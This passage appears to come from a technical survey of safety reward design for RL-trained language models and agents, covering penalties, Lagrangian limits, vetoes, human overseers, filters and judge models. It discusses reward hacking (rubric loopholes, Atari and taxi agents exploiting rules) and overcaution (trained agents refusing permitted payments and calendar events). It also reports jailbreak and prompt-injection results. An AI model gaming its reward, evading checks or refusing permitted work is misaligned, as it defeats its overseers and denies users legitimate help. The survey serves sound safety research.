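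The third rule credits an action that fulfills an outstanding requirement, such as reading a file before overwriting it. This gives the model fewer chances to farm reward than crediting every safe step would. When Li and Shi removed the credit from their full recipe, the model learned compliant behavior more slowly and less reliably. The credit still adds reward that doesn't depend on finishing the task, so the calculations for a safe bonus also apply to it.

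Their clearest experiment concerns the fourth rule. To write to a protected file, a model first had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The starting model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, so it never received credit for doing so, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a 0% success rate. One scripted demonstration raised the success rate on new examples to 100%.

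The second half of that rule is not to let a model judge its own compliance. In simulated customer service, Li and Shi applied the same penalty using either a fixed program or a copy of the model acting as critic. The critic caught every violation, but 6% of its flags were false. Violations averaged 0.38 per episode and success 33% with the program, while violations stayed at 0.94 and success at zero with the critic. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because an average of 33% over three runs, with the reported standard deviation of 47 points, means one perfect run and two complete failures.

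Li and Shi also reduce the penalty and credit once the model reliably complies, because otherwise it drifts into long episodes full of unnecessary checks. Knox and colleagues recommend raising the penalty over time, but their schedule addresses an earlier stage, when a small penalty keeps a clumsy agent acting. Removing the penalty is safest when breaking the rule has no effect on the outcome. If the forbidden action is a shortcut, the outcome reward will favor it again as soon as the penalty is gone.

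The evidence for these rules is modest. Success on TerminalBench was too low to measure how much the penalty would hurt a capable agent's performance. Results on simpler simulated tasks are encouraging, since models of up to 8 billion parameters kept high success with almost no violations, but the researchers designed those tasks and wrote their rules. Li and Shi also disclose that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. An independent replication on a stronger model would be more useful than further runs of the same kind.

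### Choosing a limit and learning the price

Instead of choosing $\lambda$ and finding out which violation rate results, a designer can choose the rate and let training find $\lambda$. The problem becomes a constrained one: maximize the probability of a correct answer while keeping the rate of listed outputs, $v(\theta)$, at or below a limit $d$. The standard approach combines the two in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

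$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = P_\theta(\text{correct}) - \lambda\,\bigl(v(\theta) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ move to increase this expression and the multiplier $\lambda$ moves to decrease it. After each batch, with measured violation rate $\hat v$ and step size $\eta$, the multiplier changes by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat v - d)\bigr)$$

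If the limit is 1%, the step size is 10 and the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 1, a batch with 6% violations raises $\lambda$ to 1.5. Further batches with 4% and then 2% violations raise it to 1.8 and 1.9, and a batch with 0.5% lowers it to 1.85. If the process settles with the limit just met, $\lambda$ is the rate at which correctness would improve if the designer allowed slightly more violations.

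Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Nguyen and colleagues use as a baseline, applies this to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and adjusts the multiplier during PPO training. Nguyen and colleagues object to the number of stages, each of which can become unstable. If a rule program already counts the violations, the multiplier adds only one line of code.

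The main advantage of a limit is that a designer can explain and defend it more easily than a weight. A limit such as "at most one output in a hundred may match the list" means the same thing for every model and reward scale. The multiplier can also rise when the model starts using a new shortcut and fall when the model stops using it, which a fixed $\lambda$ can't do.

Using a multiplier or a learned safety penalty doesn't end hand tuning. Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with three such methods, whose settings they had to tune for each robot. For the basic Lagrangian method, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for one setting and chose 1,000 for two robots and 1 for the other two. They also had to choose a risk threshold. Their own method used the same discount and prediction length for all four robots.

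Rare violations also make the multiplier $\lambda$ hard to adjust. Suppose the limit is one wiped disk per 10,000 outputs and each batch contains 1,000 outputs. Even when the model is exactly at the limit, about 90% of batches contain no wiped disk, so $\lambda$ drifts down most of the time and then jumps. A smaller step size smooths out the jumps but also makes $\lambda$ respond slowly when the model gets worse. The limit also applies to an average, so a model can meet it overall while violating it badly on one kind of prompt.

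If the model can't attempt the task without exceeding the limit $d$, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising until handing the task over earns more reward than attempting it. Once every output is a handover, violations stop and $\lambda$ falls, but groups of identical handovers produce no update, so the model may never resume its attempts. A designer can detect this by tracking the handover rate alongside $\lambda$.

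At each step, the model trains on the composite reward with the current value of $\lambda$, so the side effects are the same as for a fixed penalty of that size. In particular, GRPO starts to reinforce unlisted errors at the same value of $\lambda$. If the multiplier rises to 10 to reduce the number of wiped disks, training will encourage misspelled directories in any group like the log-file one.

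The multiplier also responds only to outputs that match the list. Suppose training brings the model with 40% correct answers, 6% listed errors and 54% unlisted errors exactly to a 1% limit on listed errors. If the freed probability spreads over the other outputs in proportion to their existing shares, the model ends up with 42.1% correct answers and 56.9% unlisted errors. $\lambda$ stops rising because the constraint is satisfied, even though 58% of the outputs are still wrong. The designer has to add the command that deletes three-day-old logs to the list before either a fixed penalty or a learned multiplier can act on it.

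## Making other reward depend on safety

When the reward is a plain sum, an output that breaks a rule keeps its task reward. The command that deletes the right logs after opening the disk to every user still gets its full point for correctness, so the penalty $\lambda$ has to outweigh that point. With a gate, the command doesn't get the point, because an output receives other reward only if it passes the safety check.

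### Five formulas and three outputs

Let $h$ be the score for helpfulness or correctness, $s$ a safety score from 0 to 1, and $v$ a veto, which is 1 if the checker rejects the output and 0 otherwise. There are at least five ways to combine them:

| Safety verdict is | Reward | Helpful, unsafe (0.9, 0) | Useless, safe (0.1, 1) | Helpful, safe (0.8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | $h + s$ | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
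| Multiplied | $h \cdot s$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Used to cancel positive reward | $h - v\max(h, 0)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Replaced by a fixed negative value | $-k$ if $v = 1$, otherwise $h$ | $-k$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ranked ahead of all else | compare $s$ first, then $h$ | third | second | first |

All five put the three outputs in the same order. The good answer earns 0.7 more than the useless one under both addition (1.8 against 1.1) and multiplication (0.8 against 0.1), and GRPO uses only the differences between rewards. The useless answer gets an advantage of −0.43 under addition and −0.56 under multiplication, so training discourages it in both cases. If the unsafe answer instead gets a fixed value of −1, the useless answer's advantage rises to +0.18. In this group, any fixed value $-k$ with $k$ above 0.6 gives the useless answer an above-average reward.

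The formulas differ more in how they score unsafe answers. Multiplication gives them all zero. Addition lets them keep their helpfulness score, so the ranking depends on the weights. If safety counts for 0.5 instead of 1, the unsafe answer earns 0.9 and the useless one 0.6. And if every answer in a group is unsafe, addition trains the model toward the most helpful one, which for a request about weapons is probably the most dangerous.

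Multiplying helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$ creates a strict gate only when $s$ is 0 or 1. With a graded safety score, an answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ earns 0.45 and beats a fully safe answer with $h = 0.4$, which earns 0.4. Since $\log(hs) = \log h + \log s$, the graded product ranks answers in the same order as a sum of logs, so the model can still trade safety for helpfulness until $s$ reaches zero.

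### Multiplication at OpenAI

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models with the reward $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a value in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score counts both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

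OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models, such as o3, by rewarding them for correctly deciding whether to refuse. This refusal training makes a model sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts asking for the same ignition circuit specifications. It answered the one phrased as a calculation and refused the one phrased as a request for instructions.

The product rewards the model for finding something useful that it can safely say. Suppose a direct answer would score 0.9 for helpfulness but has an even chance of being a severe violation. Its expected reward is 0.45, so a refusal with good alternatives that scores 0.6 is the better choice. The reward for a refusal depends on its indirect-helpfulness score, which a grader sets separately for each response, and a bare refusal earns very little.

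Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a setup like o4-mini's and differed only in safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

- **Controlled pair:** Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. There was a small decline in safety on malicious prompts about illegal activity.
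- **Production pair:** GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.
- **Severity:** On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new controlled model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

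OpenAI says it incorporated the approach into GPT-5, but the production comparison can't show how much the approach contributed, since GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The controlled pair is better evidence for the approach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying $h$ by $s$. The new method also changed the fine-tuning examples and rewarded a kind of help that refusal training had ignored, and no model in the study was trained on $h + s$. The automated helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and credits safe alternatives, which is close to what the new reward encourages, so the reviewers' preference is more convincing than the gain on that scale.

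### A product of pass-or-fail rules

Work on rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions about an answer, uses a stricter product. The ordinary rubric reward is the share of questions that a judge model answers with yes. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds questions during training to stop the model from exploiting the list. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the high score comes from a loophole, the judge rewrites the question or adds a "resist" question that rules out the loophole.

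In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric checked only whether the output was a script. The model returned Python code. The new rubric question is whether the output is a script for a broadcast and not a computer program.

The reward multiplies the usual average $\bar r$ by the results of the resist questions, each of which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = \bar{r} \times \prod_{j} s_j$$

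Without the product, a resist question is one item in the average. With ten equally weighted questions, an answer that fails only the resist question earns 0.9, while an honest but mediocre answer that passes seven questions, including that one, earns 0.7. The product reduces the first answer's reward to 0.

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with only the part of their method that repairs loopholes:

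| Benchmark | Resist questions averaged in | Resist questions as a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| InfoBench | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| FollowBench, consistent levels | 2.80 | 2.91 |

The veto did slightly better on all three benchmarks. They measure how well a model follows instructions, so the result supports using a veto against loopholes but is weak evidence about dangerous outputs. Li and colleagues also warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified rule. When the judge had no reference answer and often misidentified loopholes, the InfoBench score fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 from training with the original rubric alone.

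### Cancelling only the positive reward

The reward in image generation can be negative, so simply multiplying scores would be risky. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the model FLUX.2-dev on three scores: how much people would like the image, whether it contains what the prompt asked for, and whether it adds unwanted content. They normalized each score separately, so a positive preference score $z$ means people would like the image more than an average one.

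After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it drifted toward photographs when the prompt requested another style. They built a detector for each fault and trained again with this preference score:

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

When a detector fires, a well-liked image loses its preference reward, but an image with a score of −0.8 keeps that score. Avoiding the fault adds no reward of its own. The detectors apply only where the fault conflicts with the prompt, so a request for a photograph can't trigger the photography detector.

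The table shows the share of comparisons each trained model won against the original FLUX.2-dev, with a Gemini model as the judge. Ban and colleagues ran every experiment with each of two preference models, one trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website and a public one called PickScore.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
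| Added as a separate reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto beat addition by a wide margin, and it also won under a second judge, GPT-5.4. But it did no better than leaving the detectors out, so the comparison mostly shows that addition did damage. The veto did change the model's strengths, and the model won more often through clean text and faithfulness to the prompt. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best result, 66.0% and 62.6%. All of these results come from a single random seed, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints for each run using the same prompts on which they report results.

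Ban and colleagues explain that when the scores are added, the model can earn reward merely by satisfying the detectors. But a bonus for every clean image has the same training effect as an equal penalty for every flagged one, so this can't be the full explanation. The size of the penalty seems more important. If the detector score was normalized like the others and 5% of images had a fault, a flagged image would lose about 4.6 points relative to a clean one, however good it was. The one-sided veto takes away only the image's preference reward, which is usually 1 or 2 points at most.

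That mildness may be acceptable for garbled text on a napkin, but it makes the one-sided veto a poor choice for serious harms such as a wiped disk. Normalizing the helpfulness scores of the three outputs from the start of this section gives +0.84 for the unsafe answer, −1.40 for the useless one and +0.56 for the good one. The veto lowers the unsafe answer to 0, which is still far above the useless answer and above the new average of −0.28, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely. Ban and colleagues normalize over a whole batch and add two other scores, so their numbers would differ, but a vetoed image can still score higher than a clean one that people like less than average.

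### Withholding credit for a lucky refusal

*AUDITPLAN* does the reverse, making the reward for a safe answer depend on a correct plan. The model first writes a plan, hidden from the user, that labels the prompt as benign, an attempted jailbreak or an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and commits to answering, refusing or deflecting. A safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Without this rule, a model could earn the safety reward by refusing everything that looks suspicious, without recognizing any actual threat.

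The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 300 test prompts of each kind:

| Reward during training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no plan | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation before the answer | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Plan, with its score added to the others | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan, with the gate | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The last two rows are the important comparison because those runs share the same model, data and component scores. With the gate, successful jailbreaks fell from 72 prompts to about 35, and needless refusals fell from 33 to about 6. Leaks of hidden instructions fell from 1.0% to 0.36%, a difference of only about two prompts. The gate's figures are averages over three seeds, while those for the added version appear to come from a single run.

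The gate didn't work at every scale. Halving all three of its values brought successful jailbreaks back up to 24.6%, no better than addition. The scale of the total reward doesn't matter in GRPO, but *AUDITPLAN* also adds separate scores for safety, leakage, usefulness and format. These kept their size, so the halved gate counted for less relative to them. A setting of +1, −0.5 and −2 gave 12.9%, so a strong penalty for an unsafe answer after a correct plan seems important. These results come from single runs.

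The intended order in *AUDITPLAN* also places a safe answer with a wrong plan above a malformed plan, but the gate gives a malformed plan 0. As with unsafe answers after a wrong plan, the other scores have to contribute more than 0.5 to restore that order. Designers should compute the full reward for each case before copying this gate.

### Ranking safety first

The fifth method puts safety first, so it needs no exchange rate between safety and other reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains a simulated taxi that separately estimates each action's future reward and future rule violations. The taxi keeps only the actions that minimize expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

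In a worked example, a customer is waiting beside a road where stopping is illegal, and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h to a parking spot | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h to a parking spot | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h to a parking spot | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. A plain sum would lead to the same choice only if the penalty for a violation exceeded 40, and another situation might require a larger penalty. If the reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is large enough for every situation.

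The ranking also lets even a tiny difference in expected violations override any amount of reward. Learned estimates are never exact, so a difference of 0.001 may be noise. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, the taxi would accept an expected 0.2 violations to raise its reward from 10 to 15, but not a full violation to raise it to 20.

In a small grid world, the strict version earned a reward of 77 of a possible 79 without breaking a rule. In a variation where waiting didn't reduce the reward, it delayed picking up the passenger until evening, because its rules then allowed a late taxi to speed. Ranking the rules first doesn't stop an agent from exploiting exceptions to them. Alcaraz didn't train a taxi with an ordinary penalty, so the experiments don't show how much the ranking improves on such a penalty.

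GRPO needs a single number for each output, so it can't use the ranking directly. A designer can assign 2, 1 and 0 to the outputs ranked first, second and third in a group, but these numbers don't show how much better one output was than another. If $h$ lies between 0 and 1, subtracting more than 1 from it for each violation gives the same order, so the ranking can again be written as a large penalty.

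### Objections to multiplying by zero

Multiplying a negative score by zero raises it, a problem Alcaraz points out. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* could have this problem. It subtracts 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a rule, and multiplies the total by zero if the answer includes an invented lookup. An unsafe answer with two faulty lookups scores −0.8, but adding an invented lookup raises its score to 0. This combination may be rare, but the formula allows it. OpenAI and Li and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping every score between 0 and 1. The one-sided veto also avoids it, because it never changes a negative score.

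Shifting all the helpfulness scores upward before multiplying also works, but it makes the penalty larger, because a vetoed output loses all the reward it would otherwise have received. If a designer adds 1 to every score, a veto on an answer that scored 0.9 removes 1.9. The shift would make no difference if the safety term were added instead of multiplied.

Alcaraz also objects that an agent loses as much reward for one violation as for five, so after running one forbidden command it has no more reward to lose by running another four. Halving the score for each violation fixes this when the score is positive (8 falls to 4, then 2), but it raises a negative score (−8 rises to −4, then −2). The lack of a further penalty matters more when the harm can be repeated. An agent that has wiped one disk can wipe another, whereas a password can only leak once.

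A third difficulty arises when the gate vetoes every output in a group. The rewards are then all equal, whether at zero or at a fixed negative value, so the group produces no update. This happened in half of Chen and colleagues' groups on harmful prompts. Adding the rewards together does produce an update, but it can push the model toward the most helpful unsafe answer. A graded safety score can help, because a mild violation earns more than a severe one. Without one, the model has to produce some safe outputs before it can learn anything from the gate. OpenAI's method and *AUDITPLAN* both begin with supervised training on good examples. In *AUDITPLAN*, this training alone cut successful jailbreaks from 63% to 26.7%.

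The most serious objection for the log-file task is that cancelling reward does nothing to an error that already earns zero. The command that wipes the disk also fails to do the cleanup, so it has no correctness reward to lose. The table shows how each method fares:

| Safety verdict is | Can a violation raise a negative score? | Do five violations cost more than one? | Can a fully vetoed group teach safety? | Does a failed task lose anything more? |
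|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, per violation | No | Yes | Yes, if the counts differ | Yes |
| Multiplied, 0 or 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multiplied, graded | Yes | Yes, until $s$ reaches 0 | Yes, if $s$ differs | No |
| Used to cancel positive reward | No | No | No | No |
| Replaced by $-k$ | Only if the score was below $-k$ | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked first, by number of violations | No | Yes | Yes, if the counts differ | Yes |

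### When a veto needs a negative value

Multiplying correctness by safety changes the reward only for forbidden shortcuts that complete the task. It leaves the rewards for all eight answers to the log-file prompt unchanged, so training still discourages wiping the disk no more than misspelling a directory. It also wouldn't have changed any rewards in the earlier sample of 1,000 outputs, because all 60 listed unsafe outputs were wrong.

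A veto that cancels other reward also needs a negative value of its own when the outputs it rejects would often have failed anyway and the harm is worse than an ordinary failure. Destructive commands usually meet both conditions. Detailed instructions for a weapon usually don't meet the first, because they score well for helpfulness and losing that score is a substantial penalty. A designer can check the first condition by measuring how much other reward goes to the outputs the checker would veto. If most earn no more than a harmless failure does, cancelling that reward will have little effect.

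Chat rewards sometimes need a negative value too. If the grader gives a bare refusal a helpfulness score of 0, multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the refusal the same reward as an unsafe answer. OpenAI's reward mostly avoids this by giving credit for well-explained refusals.

The value can be small. With a plain sum, the penalty had to exceed 1 before a successful forbidden shortcut ranked below a harmless failure. When $-k$ replaces the whole reward, any positive $k$ is enough, as long as no acceptable output earns less than zero. For the log-file group, the advantages are:

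| Reward for the wiped disk | Correct | Unlisted error | Wiped disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (multiplication) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −0.25 | +1.28 | −0.67 | −1.15 |
| −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |

At $k = 0.25$, training pushes against the wiped disk much harder than against a misspelling, and it still pushes against the unlisted errors about 86% as hard as it would with the correctness reward alone. If some outputs can break several rules, the designer can use the penalty term $-k(2 - 1/n)$ for $n$ violations. One violation then lowers the reward by $k$, five lower it by $1.8k$, and no number of them lowers it by more than $2k$, so the total penalty can't grow large enough to outweigh the correctness reward.

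A negative value does bring back one side effect that multiplication avoids. In a group of seven misspellings and one wiped disk, GRPO again makes the misspellings more likely, however small the value. To limit this, the designer can write the reward as two parts:

$$R = h\,(1 - v) - k\,v$$

The first part is the gated reward, and the second is the veto penalty. Normalizing them separately, as GDPO does, and then applying $k$ keeps the side effect small when $k$ is small.

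The penalty also makes false vetoes more harmful. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct cleanup command, the reward falls to 0 under multiplication and to −0.25 with the penalty, which is lower than the reward for misspelling the directory.

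## Choosing what issues the veto

A list of forbidden commands matches an output's text or actions, whatever the user asked for, so it can't separate cases where the same command is right for one request and wrong for another. For example, deleting every log older than three days is right if the user asked for three days and wrong if the user asked for thirty. A checker can distinguish these cases by comparing the request with the command, or with the files the command deletes in a trial run. When a checker's veto triggers the penalty, coverage is the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, including errors nobody thought to list.

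Using a judge model to issue the veto helps only if the judge does more than look up a list. If it is given the list of forbidden commands and vetoes only outputs that match, the judge can't cover more than the list does, and it adds its own mistakes.

### The same errors under a list and a checker

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and any vetoed output earns −1 in place of its other reward. Let $c$ be the coverage and $f$ the false veto rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker vetoes. A correct answer then earns $(1-f) - f = 1 - 2f$ on average and a wrong answer earns $-c$, so the gap between them is

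$$1 + c - 2f$$

A list that catches 10% of errors and vetoes no correct answers gives a gap of 1.10 between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. A checker that catches 70% of errors and vetoes 5% of correct answers gives averages of 0.90 for correct answers and −0.70 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.60. A false veto narrows the gap twice as much as a caught error widens it, because it moves a correct answer from 1 to −1. If a judge only looks up the list but mistakenly vetoes 5% of correct answers, the gap is 1.00, the same as with no veto.

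The gap in reward overstates what the checker adds in GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards. The table gives the gap in average advantage for a very large group with 40% correct answers:

| Design | Gap in reward, perfect tests | Gap in advantage, perfect tests | Gap in advantage, tests that pass 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| List, 10% coverage | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
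| Checker, 70% coverage, 5% false vetoes | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.62 |

If the tests recognize every error, the correctness reward already separates right from wrong perfectly. A veto then widens the spread by more than it widens the gap, so it is useful only for singling out dangerous errors. The checker improves correctness when the tests let errors through. (The last column assumes that the tests and the verdicts err independently.)

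Uncaught errors still earn 0, which can become a problem as coverage rises. The checker in the example vetoes 44% of all outputs, which lowers the average reward to −0.06. With perfect tests, an uncaught error then earns slightly more than average and gets an advantage of +0.07, compared with −0.58 under the list and −0.82 with no veto. Changing the veto's value from −1 to −0.25 lowers that advantage to −0.47. A checker that vetoes often therefore needs a smaller penalty than a list that vetoes rarely.

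No published experiment appears to have compared a listed penalty, a safe bonus and a veto-triggered penalty on the same model and task. Ban and colleagues came close with their image-generation runs, but they compared ways of using the same two detectors. The preference for a veto over a list is based on calculations like this one and on separate studies of each kind of checker.

### Human overseers

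Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a human veto, the most direct kind, on agents learning three Atari games. A person watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over from them.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

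A penalty without blocking did worse. Agents that lost reward only after carrying out the forbidden action kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so the incentive was strong enough. Saunders and colleagues attribute the problem to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the catastrophe, it stops getting examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of the catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and had the agent always take its most likely action. If the harm is severe, the veto should therefore keep blocking actions even after training seems to have worked.

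The cost of human labor depends mostly on how rare the harm is. If a person needs $t$ seconds per observation, one observation in $\rho$ shows a catastrophe, and the imitator needs $N$ examples of catastrophes, the total time is

$$T = t \times \rho \times N$$

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one attempt every 166 frames. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempt, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days. Prompts that provoke the harm reduce this time.

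The imitator also missed some cases. A Road Runner agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the imitator blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began moving along the top of the screen to a corner and waiting for the coyote, and the imitator didn't block that. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the imitator's training data, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

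Later methods require less from the overseer. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats the start of a human takeover as the negative reward, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate a near-optimal correction. *UniIntervene++* uses a learned agent to time interventions and keeps the person as a backup.

### Filters that correct an action

In robotics, where an action is a set of numbers, a safety filter can replace an unsafe action with a safe one. If the reward doesn't account for these corrections, training does little to stop the policy from proposing unsafe actions. Designers therefore subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each correction, or an amount that grows with the size of the correction.

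*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports the best results from the second option. If $u$ is the proposed action, $u_{\text{safe}}$ the corrected one and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty, the reward is

$$R = r - \alpha\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose a filter limits an insulin dose to 2 units. Under a fixed penalty, proposals of 5 and 3 units lose the same amount, so the policy gains nothing by moving from 5 to 3. Under the squared penalty, that move cuts the loss from $9\alpha$ to $\alpha$, which creates an incentive to move toward the limit.

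The squared penalty is weak close to the limit, where a proposal of 2.1 units loses only $0.01\alpha$. If the uncorrected action goes ahead during training and each extra unit adds $g$ to the task reward, the best policy overshoots the limit by $g/(2\alpha)$, which is above zero for any $\alpha$. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance instead of its square. With a weight $\alpha$ on that distance, any overshoot lowers the total reward once $\alpha$ exceeds $g$.

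*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also stores the proposed action, not the corrected one, in the data that trains the policy. Otherwise the penalty would count against the safe action that the filter substituted. Likewise, when a language model's commands pass through a filter, the trainer has to score the command the model wrote.

Scaling the penalty still leaves a trade-off between safety and performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties for interventions made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its task reward.

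For shell commands, the size of a correction is hard to measure. The correct log-file command and the one that deletes three-day-old logs may differ by a single character, the zero in 30, so a penalty scaled to the edit would be tiny. The number of files wrongly deleted is a better measure. Like a graded safety score, it can produce an update even when the filter corrects all eight outputs in a group.

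### Rule programs that use context

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a rule program to train agents on banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. One rule denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and no account record lists them, so whether a given payment command is allowed depends on the conversation. The program tracks where each piece of text came from, so an instruction inside an email doesn't count as the user's request. Like the rule programs in Li and Shi's experiments, it always gives the same verdict on the same run.

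Yu doesn't turn the verdict into a penalty. Training uses pairs of the model's own runs on the same task, and makes the winning run more likely relative to the losing one. The winner completed the task without a violation. The loser contains a violation, and Yu cuts it off right after the forbidden call. Other versions used the same winners with different losers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on tasks it hadn't trained on, with the program switched off:

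| Losing runs | Runs with a violation | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs where the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs the rule program rejected | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The trained model committed fewer violations when more of the losing runs contained them, which is good evidence that the verdicts taught the model something specific. However, Yu counts violations with the same program that picked the losing runs, so the 10.3% measures compliance with that program's rules. On the benchmark's separate judgment of attacks, the program did about as well as direct labels of successful attacks.

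The program also issued false vetoes. It flagged 71 of 570 successful training runs, and in 26 of those it had refused the action the user requested. If the other 45 were real violations, the false veto rate was 26 in 525, or 5%.

The errors were more concentrated than that average suggests. One rule rejected every payment in the only banking task where the model had used the payment tool successfully, so the training data contained no acceptable payment. After training, permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required the agent to take an action, completion fell from 64.3% to zero because the model stopped creating calendar events. The training data contained 25 acceptable calendar events, so examples of permitted use aren't always enough to prevent this. In a separate test, a similarly trained model made no booking changes in 60 simulated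 conversations with airline customers.

Yu recommends a quick check before training, in which the designer replays the starting model's runs through the program and looks for requested actions that it blocks. The program's output identified the rule behind each blocked action, so a designer could have corrected those rules before training. Yu also keeps the program running after training as a backstop. With one trained model, it intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%.

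### Judge models

A judge model can read free text that no rule-based program can parse. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using groups of eight responses. On harmful prompts, one version of the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. A binary version was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

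The table shows both versions on Llama, with two runs each. "Passed harm" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that Jev confidently rated safe but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, rated unsafe. The table compares this share in the first 50 training steps and the second half of training. HarmBench is a test set of harmful requests, and the starting model complied with them 28.7% of the time.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Groups with no signal | Passed harm, early to late | Harmful compliance on HarmBench |
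|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 75% and 70% | 1.48% to 0.54%; 1.74% to 1.30% | 4.0% and 15.3% |
| Binary verdict | 92% and 92% | 2.41% to 3.93%; 2.00% to 3.74% | 16.3% and 16.7% |

Probabilities differ slightly between responses, so more groups produced an update than under the binary verdict. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a group with a small spread affects the update as much as one with a large spread. Among the groups with a signal, the standard deviation of the rewards early in training was about 0.06 with probabilities and 0.41 with binary verdicts. If Jev rates eight safe refusals at almost the same probability, GRPO magnifies the remaining differences, even if they are noise.

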